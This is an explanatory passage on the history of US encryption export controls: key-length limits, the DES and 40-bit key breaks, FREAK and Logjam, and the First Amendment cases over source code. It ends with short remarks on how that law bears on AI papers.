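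The plan would have changed the purpose of the export rules. A limit on key length mainly helps codebreakers who work in secret without anyone's cooperation, while escrow helps police who can ask a court for a particular person's key. Foreign governments had little reason to buy a product whose keys the Americans might obtain, so escrow was less useful against the NSA's traditional targets. It was more useful in domestic investigations, because companies prefer to sell one version of a product at home and abroad. If they built in escrow for export, Americans would get it too.

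In October 1996, the government announced a revised plan called "key recovery". It hoped that the market would develop the system for storing keys. Companies could export recoverable products of any key length after a single review. Until 1 January 1999, they could also export products without key recovery that used 56-bit keys, sixteen bits longer than before, but only if they committed to developing recoverable products.

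### The move to the Commerce Department

On 15 November 1996, President Clinton ordered the transfer of commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce list. Encryption for military use stayed on the munitions list. In a memorandum issued the same day, Clinton (1996) cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data outside the military and the market's importance to the economy. The Commerce Department carried out the transfer in an interim rule of 30 December (Federal Register, 1996).

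The law behind the Commerce controls had expired in 1994. The White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), which made the transfer, relied partly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives a president economic powers during a declared emergency. If a new export law didn't allow adequate controls on encryption, Clinton wanted encryption back on the munitions list wherever legally permitted.

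Commercial encryption was no longer officially a weapon, but it wasn't treated like other goods under Commerce's control. The order let the Secretary of Commerce consider whether foreign companies already sold similar products, but didn't require the Secretary to grant a licence if they did. Commerce rules also usually exempted published software, but encryption software didn't qualify unless the department had first released it from the special encryption controls. The transfer therefore kept several of the munitions list features that companies had disliked most.

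The administration retreated from the key-recovery conditions in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. It relaxed controls on 56-bit products generally, and on stronger products for subsidiaries of American companies, insurers and some other customers. In September 1999, it announced that companies would be able to export encryption of any key length to most users after a technical review.

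The regulations of 14 January 2000 ended the long dispute over key length for most commercial customers. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still reviewed products before sale, received reports afterwards, and could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern". Controls were lighter for mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, which companies could export anywhere under the encryption rules after a review (Federal Register, 2000).

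The January rules also relaxed the controls for open-source programmers, who publish their source code for others to use and improve. They could now export encryption source code under a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions, if they didn't require a fee or royalty for products made with it. They had to notify the government of what they had published. The rules were unclear about ready-to-run programs made from this code. In October 2000, a rule in the Federal Register (2000) extended the exception to these programs if they were free of charge.

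Later changes mostly reduced the remaining formalities. From June 2002, companies could for the first time export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most countries without a licence, after a 30-day review (Federal Register, 2002). The government still claimed some control over the technology abroad. The Federal Register's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) added a reminder that American rules could apply to foreign products developed from certain American encryption exports.

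### What the rules control now

Encryption is still a controlled export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items*, the current regulation, by default requires a licence to export listed encryption products, software and technology to any country except Canada, but it exempts most of them. Companies can usually rely on a standing permission called License Exception ENC, and products that meet the mass-market test are no longer subject to the special encryption controls once the company or the government has classified them.

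The remaining licences mainly concern sensitive products and customers. Officials consider applications case by case and can grant a company a four-year arrangement to sell unlimited quantities of certain products to "more sensitive" government users. These arrangements can't cover countries that the United States embargoes or considers supporters of terrorism. *BIS Publishes New Encryption Rule*, a law firm's summary, notes that government customers include even state-owned schools and universities.

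Published encryption source code is now controlled much less strictly than it was under the munitions list. If the code is publicly available, it is "not subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), apart from a duty to notify the government in some cases. It therefore falls outside the regulations altogether, which goes further than a licence exception. This no longer depends on whether the author charges a royalty for commercial products built with the code. Code that a company keeps private doesn't qualify, even if it does exactly the same thing.

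The exemption for published code is hard to reconcile with the government's stated reason for controlling encryption software. The regulation repeats Clinton's 1996 position that the controls apply because of the software's "functional capacity to encrypt information", not because of any ideas it conveys. But a program encrypts just as well after its author publishes it. The exemption makes more sense as an admission that controlling published code is impractical, or legally risky, than as a judgement that it is harmless.

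The same regulations now cover advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed parts of those regulations that November, but its summary of the changes doesn't mention encryption.

The regulation requires programmers who publish encryption source code to email the government the code's internet address or a copy only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography". That roughly means proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. *Encryption items NOT Subject to the EAR*, a guidance page from the Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the duty more broadly and treats published encryption source code as exempt once the author has sent the notice. The regulation has more legal weight than the guidance, but a cautious programmer might send the email anyway.

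## What the export controls achieved and what they cost

By the time the government lifted most limits on key length in January 2000, outsiders had broken both key lengths it had preferred for export, a 40-bit key in 1995 and a 56-bit key in 1998. These results are the most certain because anyone could check them. The sales companies lost and the intelligence the NSA could keep collecting are much harder to measure, because both depend on what people would have bought under different rules.

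### Breaking a 40-bit key

In July 1995, Hal Finney, a member of the cypherpunks mailing list, published a recording of an encrypted order sent to Netscape's online shop and challenged others to decrypt it. The exportable version of Netscape's popular web browser used a 128-bit key but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, leaving the 40 secret bits that the export arrangement allowed.

Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computer science institute INRIA, found the key in eight days. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at INRIA and two other French institutions to search slightly more than half the possible keys. Another group had found it about two hours earlier. Later that August, volunteers on the internet pooled their computers and solved a second challenge in less than 32 hours.

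*WhiSSLing in the Dark* (1995), a news report, describes how Netscape tried to reassure its customers by putting the cost of the computing time at about $10,000 and saying that thieves had cheaper ways to get credit card numbers. Doligez disputed the figure but agreed with the conclusion. In January 1996, an MIT undergraduate, Andrew Twyman, did the same job in eight days on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. Its manufacturer put the cost at $584 a message, roughly the cost of eight days' use if the machine lasts three years. Netscape had a point about credit cards, but a company might pay $584 to read a rival's confidential bid.

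The browser had another weakness besides its short key. In September 1995, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner found that they could predict the random numbers Netscape used to make its keys, which let them recover a key within a few hours on one workstation. This weakness was Netscape's own mistake, and a longer key wouldn't have fixed it.

### Breaking a 56-bit key

Officials maintained that 56-bit DES was impractical to break. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that opposed the controls, built a machine to prove them wrong. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) quotes a Justice Department official who testified to a Senate subcommittee that year. He said that breaking one DES message had taken 14,000 Pentium-level computers more than four months, and that the FBI had no such resources.

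In EFF's machine, an ordinary personal computer controlled about 1,500 custom chips. Together, the chips held some 37,000 search units, each testing 2.5 million keys a second. The units discarded almost all the wrong keys, and the computer checked the few that remained. An ordinary processor is much slower at this because most of its circuitry does other things.

The machine began work on a public challenge on 13 July 1998 and found the key 56 hours later, after searching only a quarter of the possible keys. This took a little luck, as EFF had designed the machine to take 4.5 days on average. The project's budget was about $210,000, including $130,000 for parts. The core team had fewer than ten people, none of them full-time, and volunteers wrote the software.

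A large network of volunteers had won the previous round of the same competition in 39 days. But Whitfield Diffie pointed out in EFF's press release that a vast internet collaboration is useless for attacking real secrets, because nobody can hide it. A spy or a criminal could hide a machine like EFF's in a back room.

The demonstration also made an earlier exchange in Congress look misleading. In June 1997, according to EFF, the FBI's director asked the NSA's deputy director how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would take to break a message. The deputy director replied, "64 bits, 7,000 years". That may be right for a Cray, but a serious attacker wouldn't buy one. At EFF's prices, $3 million would pay for the parts of about 23 machines. If keys for a 64-bit cipher could be tested as quickly as DES keys, those machines would find one in about 50 days on average.

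### Weak encryption at home

The rules let American companies sell encryption of any strength to Americans, but many sold them the same weak version they exported. The National Research Council explained that American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so a strong product sold only at home would lose about half its potential customers. Writing a second version with a different key length was fairly cheap, but marketing, supporting and maintaining two versions cost much more.

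Netscape made two versions of its browser. Americans could buy a boxed copy with 128-bit encryption or download the 40-bit version, and far more used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it, but the council expected that many wouldn't. The FBI told the council that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products inside the United States. The bureau was worried about losing wiretaps, so it may not have seen this as a drawback.

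Controls on encryption used for secrecy also hindered other kinds of protection. Kerberos, a system that lets computers check who their users are, used DES for these checks and, optionally, for keeping messages private. The government had no objection to exporting identity checks, but most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all the encryption code to avoid legal trouble, which also disabled the identity checks. As far as the council knew, nobody had obtained a formal ruling on whether a version that only checked identity could be exported more freely.

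A multinational company also told the council about a break-in at its customer support offices in China, where intruders had apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage. But a Chinese company owned the site, so it did not easily fit the State Department's informal practice for American-controlled offices.

### What foreigners could buy elsewhere

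Critics of the controls said that foreign customers could buy encryption from suppliers outside the United States. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began counting these alternatives in 1993 and had found 656 encryption products from 29 other countries by December 1997. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) raised the count to 805 products from 35 countries. At least 167 of those products offered ciphers stronger than DES.

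Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed coalition that campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, a security software company. Readers can still check the count because the survey listed the products by name, but the count doesn't measure how many people used the products or how good they were.

In 1996 the National Research Council looked at the brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found alarming flaws. One British product accepted a one-character key. Others encouraged users to choose short, guessable passwords, so a 56-bit cipher gave much less than 56 bits of protection. Trusted Information Systems had obtained copies of fewer than 10 percent of the products on its list. The council didn't think that comparable American products were better on average. Hoffman and colleagues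 also judged foreign and American quality comparable, but given the flaws the council found, that doesn't mean either was good.

A larger gap in the critics' case was that most of these products did nothing except encrypt, and few people will install a separate program for that. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, published in January 1996, found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign manufacturer. Someone in Madrid who wanted a word processor or a browser still had to use an American one, with whatever encryption it included.

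By the late 1990s this was starting to change. Hoffman and colleagues cite an advisory panel's account of Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. In about four years it grew to 250 employees and took half of the European internet banking market. Encryption made up at most a tenth of its revenue, so the American firms had lost much more than encryption sales.

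The surveys also had a political use. A 1999 U.S. Senate bill would have allowed the export of strong encryption wherever foreign products of the same strength were generally available. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* claims that the 1999 count "arguably" led to changes in the controls. The White House announced the end of most key-length limits three months after the count was published, but by then it had many other reasons to do so.

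### Estimates of lost sales

The National Research Council collected the industry's own figures for the harm to American companies. The figures came from three trade groups funded by software and computer companies, and the groups' members wanted looser rules.

| Trade group | What it estimated | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a survey by the National Computer Security Association | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
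| Business Software Alliance | Revenue at risk in 1993 | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Revenue exposed in 2000, encryption products | $3–6 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Revenue exposed in 2000, associated computer systems | $30–60 billion |

Only the $160 million is an estimate of sales that companies had already lost. The others are much looser estimates of revenue that companies might lose. National security officials thought the industry had considerably overstated its lost sales.

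Sales lost to the export rules are hard to count. If a foreign bank chooses a Swiss supplier over an American one, the reason may have been the rules or the price, and the bank doesn't have to say which. The value of a lost sale is also hard to measure. People bought Lotus Notes, a program for working in groups, for its collaboration features, but the council thought the program wouldn't have been viable without encryption. If the rules prevented a sale, the loss could be the price of the whole program or only the small part of it that customers would pay for encryption.

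Other errors led to underestimates of American companies' losses. A foreign customer who expected trouble with licences might never contact an American company, so nobody would record the lost sale. Some companies would criticise the rules only in confidence, because they feared that open complaints would harm their next licence application.

The council couldn't determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, but it put the minimum at a few hundred million dollars a year. That figure is the value of the affected market, not of the sales the controls prevented, and the council didn't think it was large enough to settle the argument.

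### FREAK and Logjam

In 2015, researchers discovered that the weak encryption of the 1990s could still endanger people who had never needed it. When a browser connects to a secure website, it lists the kinds of encryption it supports and the server picks one. In the 1990s, programmers added deliberately weak "export" options to this list so that American software could connect to its exported versions. Many servers kept these options after the rules changed. Removing them might have cut off users with old browsers, and keeping them seemed harmless because two modern programs would use stronger encryption.

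That reasoning fails if an attacker can sit between the two programs and alter their messages while they choose. A team from INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA found the first such attack, FREAK, which became public in March 2015. It worked like this:

1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA encryption, and the attacker changes the request to the export kind.
2. The server sends a 512-bit RSA key, the longest that the old export arrangement allowed for exchanging keys.
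3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key even though it didn't ask for one.
4. The attacker works out the matching private key, and can then read and change everything the two sides send.

By 2015 the fourth step took a few hours and about $100 of rented computing. Many servers also used the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker could do the work once and reuse the result. When the attack became public, a University of Michigan team scanned web servers and found that about 37 percent of those with browser-trusted certificates would still supply an export key.

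Logjam followed in May and attacked the Diffie-Hellman key exchange in a similar way. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself. The server signed its numbers but not its choice of encryption, so the browser couldn't tell that someone had tampered with it. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015), which described the attack, found that 8.4 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable. Most of the work of breaking an exchange depends only on the prime number it uses, and 82 percent of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of preparation on that prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute.

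These figures are counts of servers that an attacker could have exploited, not of actual attacks. The people who left the old options on for fifteen years and those who wrote the faulty browsers share the blame. But nobody would have built an intentionally weak mode into web encryption without the export rules, and the government had no way to recall that mode when it repealed the rules.

### The case for delay

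The government's best argument was that most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, if any. If the dominant browsers and office programs have weak encryption or none, most of the world's traffic stays readable, even though a determined person can find something better.

The National Research Council largely accepted this, finding that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide because American products made up a large share of the market and few foreign companies offered anything similar. The effect was probably greatest on smaller companies and poorer governments, which were less able to build their own systems. These governments included some whose messages the NSA most feared losing access to.

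The controls had little effect on the major powers, which already designed their own ciphers. The council also thought the most hostile governments would probably be willing to pirate American software. Encryption was also rare inside the United States, even though people there could legally buy it at any strength. The council thought the controls and a lack of interest in security were both responsible, but it couldn't say how much each contributed.

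Inman put more weight on lack of interest. He told Corrigan-Gibbs in 2014 that "there was no demand" for encryption outside governments, even after many good systems became available. In a comment on Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014), a reader named Paul called this "a mite disingenuous". He argued that the rules had made encryption more expensive by forcing companies to maintain separate versions for home and abroad. Encryption is also more useful when the people you write to have it, so anything that deters early users also discourages others.

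Inman is probably right about the years when he ran the agency. Few businesses had computer networks to protect, and American companies were slow to buy DES equipment they were free to use in the United States. Paul's objection is stronger for the 1990s, when Netscape and others were ready to give encryption to millions of people who hadn't asked for it. Even then, the rules can't fully explain why encryption spread slowly, because most web pages were still sent unencrypted ten years after the limits on key length ended.

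Outsiders can't judge what the delay was worth. They would need to know which messages the NSA read because of the controls and what the government did with them.

### Did the policy fail?

After moving encryption export controls to the Commerce Department in 1996, the government kept limits on key length for three more years. Those limits worked on finished products because large companies don't ship products in defiance of the law. Senior intelligence officials had only hoped for a delay, and they got one, though nobody can say how long it was. A writer in Foreign Policy In Focus therefore oversimplified in 2026 when he or she described the 1996 move as an admission that nobody could contain published mathematics. The same writer thinks the 2026 order against two Anthropic models mainly hurt defenders.

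The government's attempt to use export permission to spread key recovery failed. By January 2000, companies could export strong products to most customers without giving anyone a spare key. The government also wanted to monitor what the industry was building, and it could still do so after the limits ended, because the Bureau of Export Administration kept reviewing products before sale.

The limits on key length are better described as outdated than as failed, but they became outdated before the government removed them. Inman wanted DES to keep out everyone but a well-equipped government. A short key can do that only while codebreaking is too expensive for everyone else. A student with one computer could break 40-bit keys by January 1996, and a small charity could break 56-bit keys by July 1998. From then on, the limits exposed users to ordinary thieves and competitors as well as to the NSA.

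## Bernstein, Karn and Junger: is code protected speech?

In May 1978, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sent President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, a memo about the export rules for cryptography. It concluded that, under the existing rules, the government couldn't constitutionally require people to get a licence before sharing cryptographic ideas they had developed themselves. The State Department kept the rules, and in the 1990s a graduate student, an engineer and a law professor challenged them in court.

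### The Justice Department's warning

A requirement to get a licence before speaking is a prior restraint, meaning it blocks speech before anyone has heard it. American courts dislike prior restraints more than punishment after the fact. In her December 1996 ruling, Patel quoted the Supreme Court's explanation that the threat of punishment "chills" speech while a prior restraint "freezes" it. A publisher facing prosecution gets a trial and an appeal before any penalty takes effect, but someone waiting for a licence can't speak in the meantime, and an official can refuse the licence without convincing a judge.

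The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, a short summary of the 1978 memo, identifies the lack of meaningful safeguards as the main objection. The Justice Department restated its reasoning in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981). The rules were so broad that they covered almost anyone who might convey technical data to a foreigner in a talk or conversation. The lawyers thought the government could keep this broad coverage for cryptography if it set more precise standards for granting and refusing licences and took on the burden of getting a court to review any refusal promptly.

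Inman proposed something similar in January 1979, when he said that any limit on publishing inside the country should need a judge's approval. But the State Department's proposed revision of the rules, published in December 1980, didn't include court review. It tried to narrow the range of people who needed a licence. The Office of Legal Counsel considered three situations that the new wording might cover:

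- An American company contracts to help a foreign firm acquire or use a technology. The government can require a licence, because the advice is part of a larger transaction that it has the power to control.
- A company gives out technical data to promote a sale. The government can probably require a licence here too, because courts give advertising less protection than other speech.
- Someone with no connection to a foreign firm shares data, knowing that a listener might take it abroad and use it to make arms. A licensing requirement is presumptively unconstitutional.

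The third situation includes most academics. In a later memo, *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984), the Office of Legal Counsel's lawyers recalled their examples of a university lecturer and an engineer discussing theory with foreign friends at home. They found that the latest draft of the regulations still raised "serious constitutional questions". They also said they couldn't conceive of circumstances in which the government could constitutionally restrict the export of information already in the public domain.

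In July 1981 the Office of Legal Counsel applied the same analysis to proposed Commerce Department rules on technical data and again found an unconstitutional prior restraint. The House Committee on Government Operations reported that Commerce had already used its export regulations in February 1980 to bar foreign scientists from a conference in California on new computer technology. After the State Department objected, Commerce let them attend but put conditions on the technical data that speakers could share.

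None of these memos had the force of a court ruling. The committee described the area as "virtually devoid of constitutional testing". The State Department rarely enforced its technical data rules against academics, so courts had few chances to review them.

### Edler's contract with a French firm

The leading case of the period, *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), concerned a tape-wrapping process, not codes. Edler, an American aerospace company, agreed to give a French firm technical help with the process. The State Department refused its application for export licences. Edler had begun sending the information while it waited for a decision, and continued after the refusal. A jury convicted the company.

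Edler argued that technical information was speech and that the government couldn't require a licence for it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, accepted part of this argument and ordered a new trial. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the court upheld the licensing system but read it narrowly. The rules covered technical data only if it was "significantly and directly related" to a specific item on the munitions list. If the information had both peaceful and military uses, the exporter needed a licence only if it knew or had reason to know that the recipient intended the prohibited use.

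The Office of Legal Counsel compared Edler's position to that of someone who agrees to help rob a bank and supplies information for the robbery. The law can punish the helper even though he contributed only words. The comparison is imperfect because robbing a bank is a crime, while a French firm breaks no American law by making arms in France. The lawyers thought the government's interest in keeping sensitive technology from foreign arms makers was strong enough to make up for that difference.

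They also suspected that the court had been too generous to exporters. A foreign firm that learns a sensitive technique can decide years later to make weapons with it, so its intentions at the time of the transfer are a poor guide to the danger. This point is reasonable and applies to any technique with many uses. But it supports controls on people who help a particular foreign customer, which are very different from controls on people who publish.

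*Edler* did little to help programmers because it narrowed the definition of technical data, while by the 1990s the State Department was treating encryption source code as a defence article, the same category as rifles.

### Daniel Bernstein asks for permission

Bernstein was a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, when he devised Snuffle, a cipher that used a hash function to keep messages secret. The State Department didn't control hash functions that only detected changes to data, but Snuffle showed that a few extra lines of code could turn one into a cipher that it did control.

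Bernstein had described Snuffle in an academic paper and in two short programs written in C, a common programming language. One program encrypted and the other decrypted. On 30 June 1992, he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. His ordeal, as Patel recounts it, went like this:

1. In August 1992, the department replied that Snuffle was a defence article. It added that a commercial product containing Snuffle might escape State Department control.
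2. After months of angry letters, Bernstein still didn't know whether this answer covered his paper. In July 1993, he asked for separate decisions on five items: the paper, the two programs, an explanation of how to use Snuffle, and instructions for programming a computer to run it.
3. In October 1993, the department told him that all five were defence articles.
4. He sued in February 1995. That June, the department said it had meant only the two programs. The explanation and the instructions were technical data, and the paper didn't appear to be even that.
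5. In July 1996, the department finally stated that the paper was "not subject to the ITAR".

Bernstein needed four years and a lawsuit to learn that he could publish an academic paper, and a less stubborn student would probably have given up in 1993. The department's final position was much milder than its first. It also conceded that it wouldn't treat publishing or teaching the two explanatory items as exports needing a licence, unless the aim was to help a foreigner operate the software.

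### Patel's three rulings

On 15 April 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel refused the government's request to dismiss the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, this was the first time she held that source code counted as speech under the First Amendment. She reasoned that a programming language is still a language, which people who know it can read. The government objected that code makes a machine do something. Patel answered that recipes and instruction manuals also exist to get things done, and that a player piano roll is no less protected because a machine reads it.

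That ruling let the case proceed without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. A law can restrict speech if the government has a good enough reason and uses acceptable means.

In December 1996, Patel decided that the means were unacceptable. She applied a test from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a cinema owner had challenged a state law that made him submit films to a board of censors. The Supreme Court didn't ban film licensing altogether, but it required safeguards against abuse. As Patel sets them out, a licensing scheme for speech must do three things:

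- The licensing body may hold up the speech only for a brief, fixed period before a court can review the matter.
- A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
- The censor must go to court to suppress the speech and must prove the case for suppressing it.

The munitions list rules failed on all three points because the State Department had no deadline and didn't have to defend its refusals in court. Eighteen years earlier, the Justice Department had recommended prompt court review, with the burden on the government.

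The government's main defence was that it controlled programs like Snuffle because of what they did, regardless of who wrote them or what ideas they expressed. Patel replied that this missed the danger of licensing. An official with unlimited discretion can punish views he dislikes, or silence an applicant by never answering, and this may be impossible to prove. For the same reason, the Supreme Court had struck down a city ordinance that let a mayor decide which newspapers could put vending boxes on public property.

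She thought most of the arms rules were ordinary trade regulation and raised no such problem, but that the encryption entry was aimed at a field of applied science and at what people in that field wrote. National security alone wasn't enough to justify it. She relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War.

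Bernstein argued that the First Amendment includes a right to speak confidentially, which would protect encryption itself. Patel declined to decide this, and protected Snuffle as a piece of writing about encryption. She found the definition of "export" clear enough and rejected the claim that the regulations as a whole were too broad, but she found the exemption for academic information too vague.

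By then, President Clinton had already ordered commercial encryption moved to the Commerce Department's control, so Patel had ruled on regulations that were about to stop applying to Snuffle. Bernstein added the Commerce Department to his lawsuit and started again.

The Commerce rules did not restrict printed source code but required a licence to export the same code electronically. In August 1997, Patel found these rules unconstitutional too, partly because they treated encryption differently from other software. She also thought the distinction between print and electronic media made little sense. She accepted that companies selling encryption abroad might have no interest in expressing anything, but the rules also applied to scholars. The First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes her list of the activities the rules restrained, including "teaching a class, publishing their ideas, speaking at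 conferences".

Patel forbade the government to enforce the rules against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. Two weeks later, she suspended her order while the government appealed.

### The Ninth Circuit divides

Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the appeal in December 1997 and ruled for Bernstein, by two votes to one, on 6 May 1999. Fletcher (1999), who wrote the court's opinion, described the Commerce rules as a "prepublication licensing scheme" that gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. The department was supposed to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but the president had no deadline. Applicants couldn't ask a judge to review a refusal.

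Fletcher compared source code to a mathematician's equations or an economist's graphs. Cryptographers write code to show one another exactly how a method works, and an English description may leave out the details where mistakes occur. She stressed that her ruling was narrow. She didn't hold that all software was expressive, and she left open the status of object code, which hardly anyone reads.

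Judge Myron Bright joined her but saw merit in the other side's argument. He thought source code deserved protection as a way for programmers to communicate, but not in its function of controlling machines. He suggested that the Supreme Court might want to settle the question.

Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought that encryption source code was chiefly a device for controlling a computer. Most people who export it want to help others keep messages private, and most people who receive it want to use it. Very few of them could follow the code, let alone want to discuss it. He therefore saw the export of encryption as conduct that is only occasionally expressive, and thought the courts shouldn't strike down the entire licensing scheme because of those occasions. Bernstein could still argue that the rules were unconstitutional as the government had applied them to him.

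Nelson was right about most encryption exports. A bank that bought an American security program in 1999 had no interest in its author's ideas. Nelson's approach would have allowed the government to license that sale while leaving a scholar free to object. But the scholar would have to go to court first, and a student who doesn't know whether a paper is a munition may decide not to sue. Fletcher also had a good answer to the argument that code loses protection because a machine can act on it. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, which would still be speech.

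Fletcher and Nelson were partly answering different questions. Fletcher asked whether people ever use code to convey ideas to each other, which they plainly do, while Nelson asked what people mainly use it for. Courts have since given weight to both considerations.

### How the ruling disappeared

The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges. A majority of the eligible judges agreed, and on 30 September 1999 the court ordered the rehearing and withdrew the May opinion (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). Two weeks earlier, the White House had announced that it would end most limits on key length.

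The larger panel never decided the case. The January 2000 rules had removed Bernstein's main complaint by letting people publish encryption source code. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel on 11 April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Bernstein filed a new complaint in January 2002, arguing that the remaining rules were still too burdensome. Patel ruled against him in July 2003 because he lacked standing, meaning he hadn't shown that the rules were causing him a real injury.

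The government had now changed the rules twice at a convenient moment. Bernstein could publish, so his supporters could reasonably say that he had won. But the government had also avoided a final ruling that would have limited what it could do next time. It isn't clear that officials intended this, since the industry, the foreign competition and the broken keys gave them plenty of other reasons to loosen the controls.

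### Philip Karn's floppy disk

Philip Karn's case was simpler. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* included many pages of printed source code for ciphers. In 1994, Karn asked the State Department whether he could export the book, and it said he could, because the book was in the public domain. He then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department told him the disk was a defence article.

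Karn appealed twice within the department. In a letter of 13 June 1995, the U.S. Department of State (1995) confirmed that the disk was on the munitions list. Anyone in the world could legally buy the book and type in or scan the listings to reproduce the disk's contents. The government answered that the disk was a functionally different product. Copying a long program from paper takes time and skill, and one wrong character can ruin it, while a program on disk is ready to use.

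That small difference might have delayed a careless amateur by a few weekends, but it would hardly have hindered a foreign intelligence agency, which could pay someone to type in the code.

Judge Charles Richey dismissed Karn's lawsuit in March 1996, about three weeks before Patel's first ruling. He assumed that source code was speech but still ruled for the government. Because he thought the rules targeted the disk's function, he used the more lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card. Under that test, a law may burden expression if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more expression than it needs to. Richey thought the export rules met this test, and he wouldn't second-guess the president's judgement of the danger.

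In January 1997, an appeals court sent Karn's case back because the Commerce Department had taken over encryption export controls. The government defended the new rules in a *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* and described Karn as seeking to distribute "powerful" encryption worldwide without restriction. No appeals court ruled on his free-speech claim.

Patel and Richey agreed, or were willing to assume, that code was speech, but they disagreed about which test applied. If the rules are a licensing scheme for speech, the government loses unless it provides the *Freedman* safeguards, however serious the danger. If the rules regulate conduct and only incidentally affect speech, a judge weighs the danger against the burden on speech, and judges usually trust the government's account of dangers to national security.

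### Peter Junger's textbook

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. He wanted to put some encryption programs on his website for his students and other readers. In 1997, he asked the Commerce Department whether several items needed an export licence, and it decided that most of the programs did. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code without a licence, but an electronic version would need one if it included controlled software.

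District judge James Gwin ruled against Junger in 1998. He thought encryption code was essentially functional, as Nelson did a year later, and held that exporting it wasn't protected expression.

On 4 April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. They also said that courts should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, which is closer to Richey's approach than to Patel's. Because the Commerce rules had changed in January, the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were constitutional.

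A year later, the Second Circuit reached a similar position in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law behind the order targeted what the program did.

### Which rulings bind other judges

American trial judges must follow the Supreme Court and the appeals court for their region. The Supreme Court has never ruled on encryption code. A trial judge's decision binds only the parties, but other judges can follow it if they find it convincing.

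| Ruling | What the court decided | Force today |
|---|---|---|
| *Edler*, Ninth Circuit, 1978 | The government may license technical help to a foreign firm, within limits | Binding in western states, though it interpreted an older statute |
| *Karn*, trial court, 1996 | Controls on a disk of source code are constitutional | Not binding |
| *Bernstein*, trial court, 1996–1997 | Source code is speech, and both sets of export rules are prior restraints | Not binding |
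| *Bernstein*, Ninth Circuit, May 1999 | The Commerce rules are an unconstitutional prior restraint | None, because the court withdrew it |
| *Junger*, Sixth Circuit, 2000 | The First Amendment protects source code | Binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
| *Corley*, Second Circuit, 2001 | Code is speech, but the government may regulate what it does | Binding in Connecticut, New York and Vermont |

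*Junger* is better legal authority than the often-cited *Bernstein* for the claim that code is speech, but its holding is much narrower. No binding decision from this period holds that export controls on published source code are unconstitutional. Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein* came closest. It is not precedent, though lawyers can still use its arguments.

### AI papers

A paper on AI safety has about as much First Amendment protection as technical writing can get. Even in the 1990s, the State Department eventually chose not to restrict Bernstein's paper. A researcher who publishes a better safety-training method and has no foreign customer is in the situation where the Justice Department considered a licence requirement presumptively unconstitutional.

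That protection weakens if the researcher works for a specific client. Suppose an American consultant signs a contract to help a foreign defence ministry build a flaw-finding tool, and supplies only written advice. *Edler* suggests that the government can require a licence for that advice if the export rules cover it and she has reason to know how the ministry will use it. The government would have a much weaker case if she had first published the same advice in a journal.

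The Justice Department also allowed an exception for a "grave and immediate threat to national security". In the *Progressive* case, a judge accepted that an article about the hydrogen bomb posed such a threat, but nobody has shown that a paper on misuse filters could do comparable harm.

### AI source code

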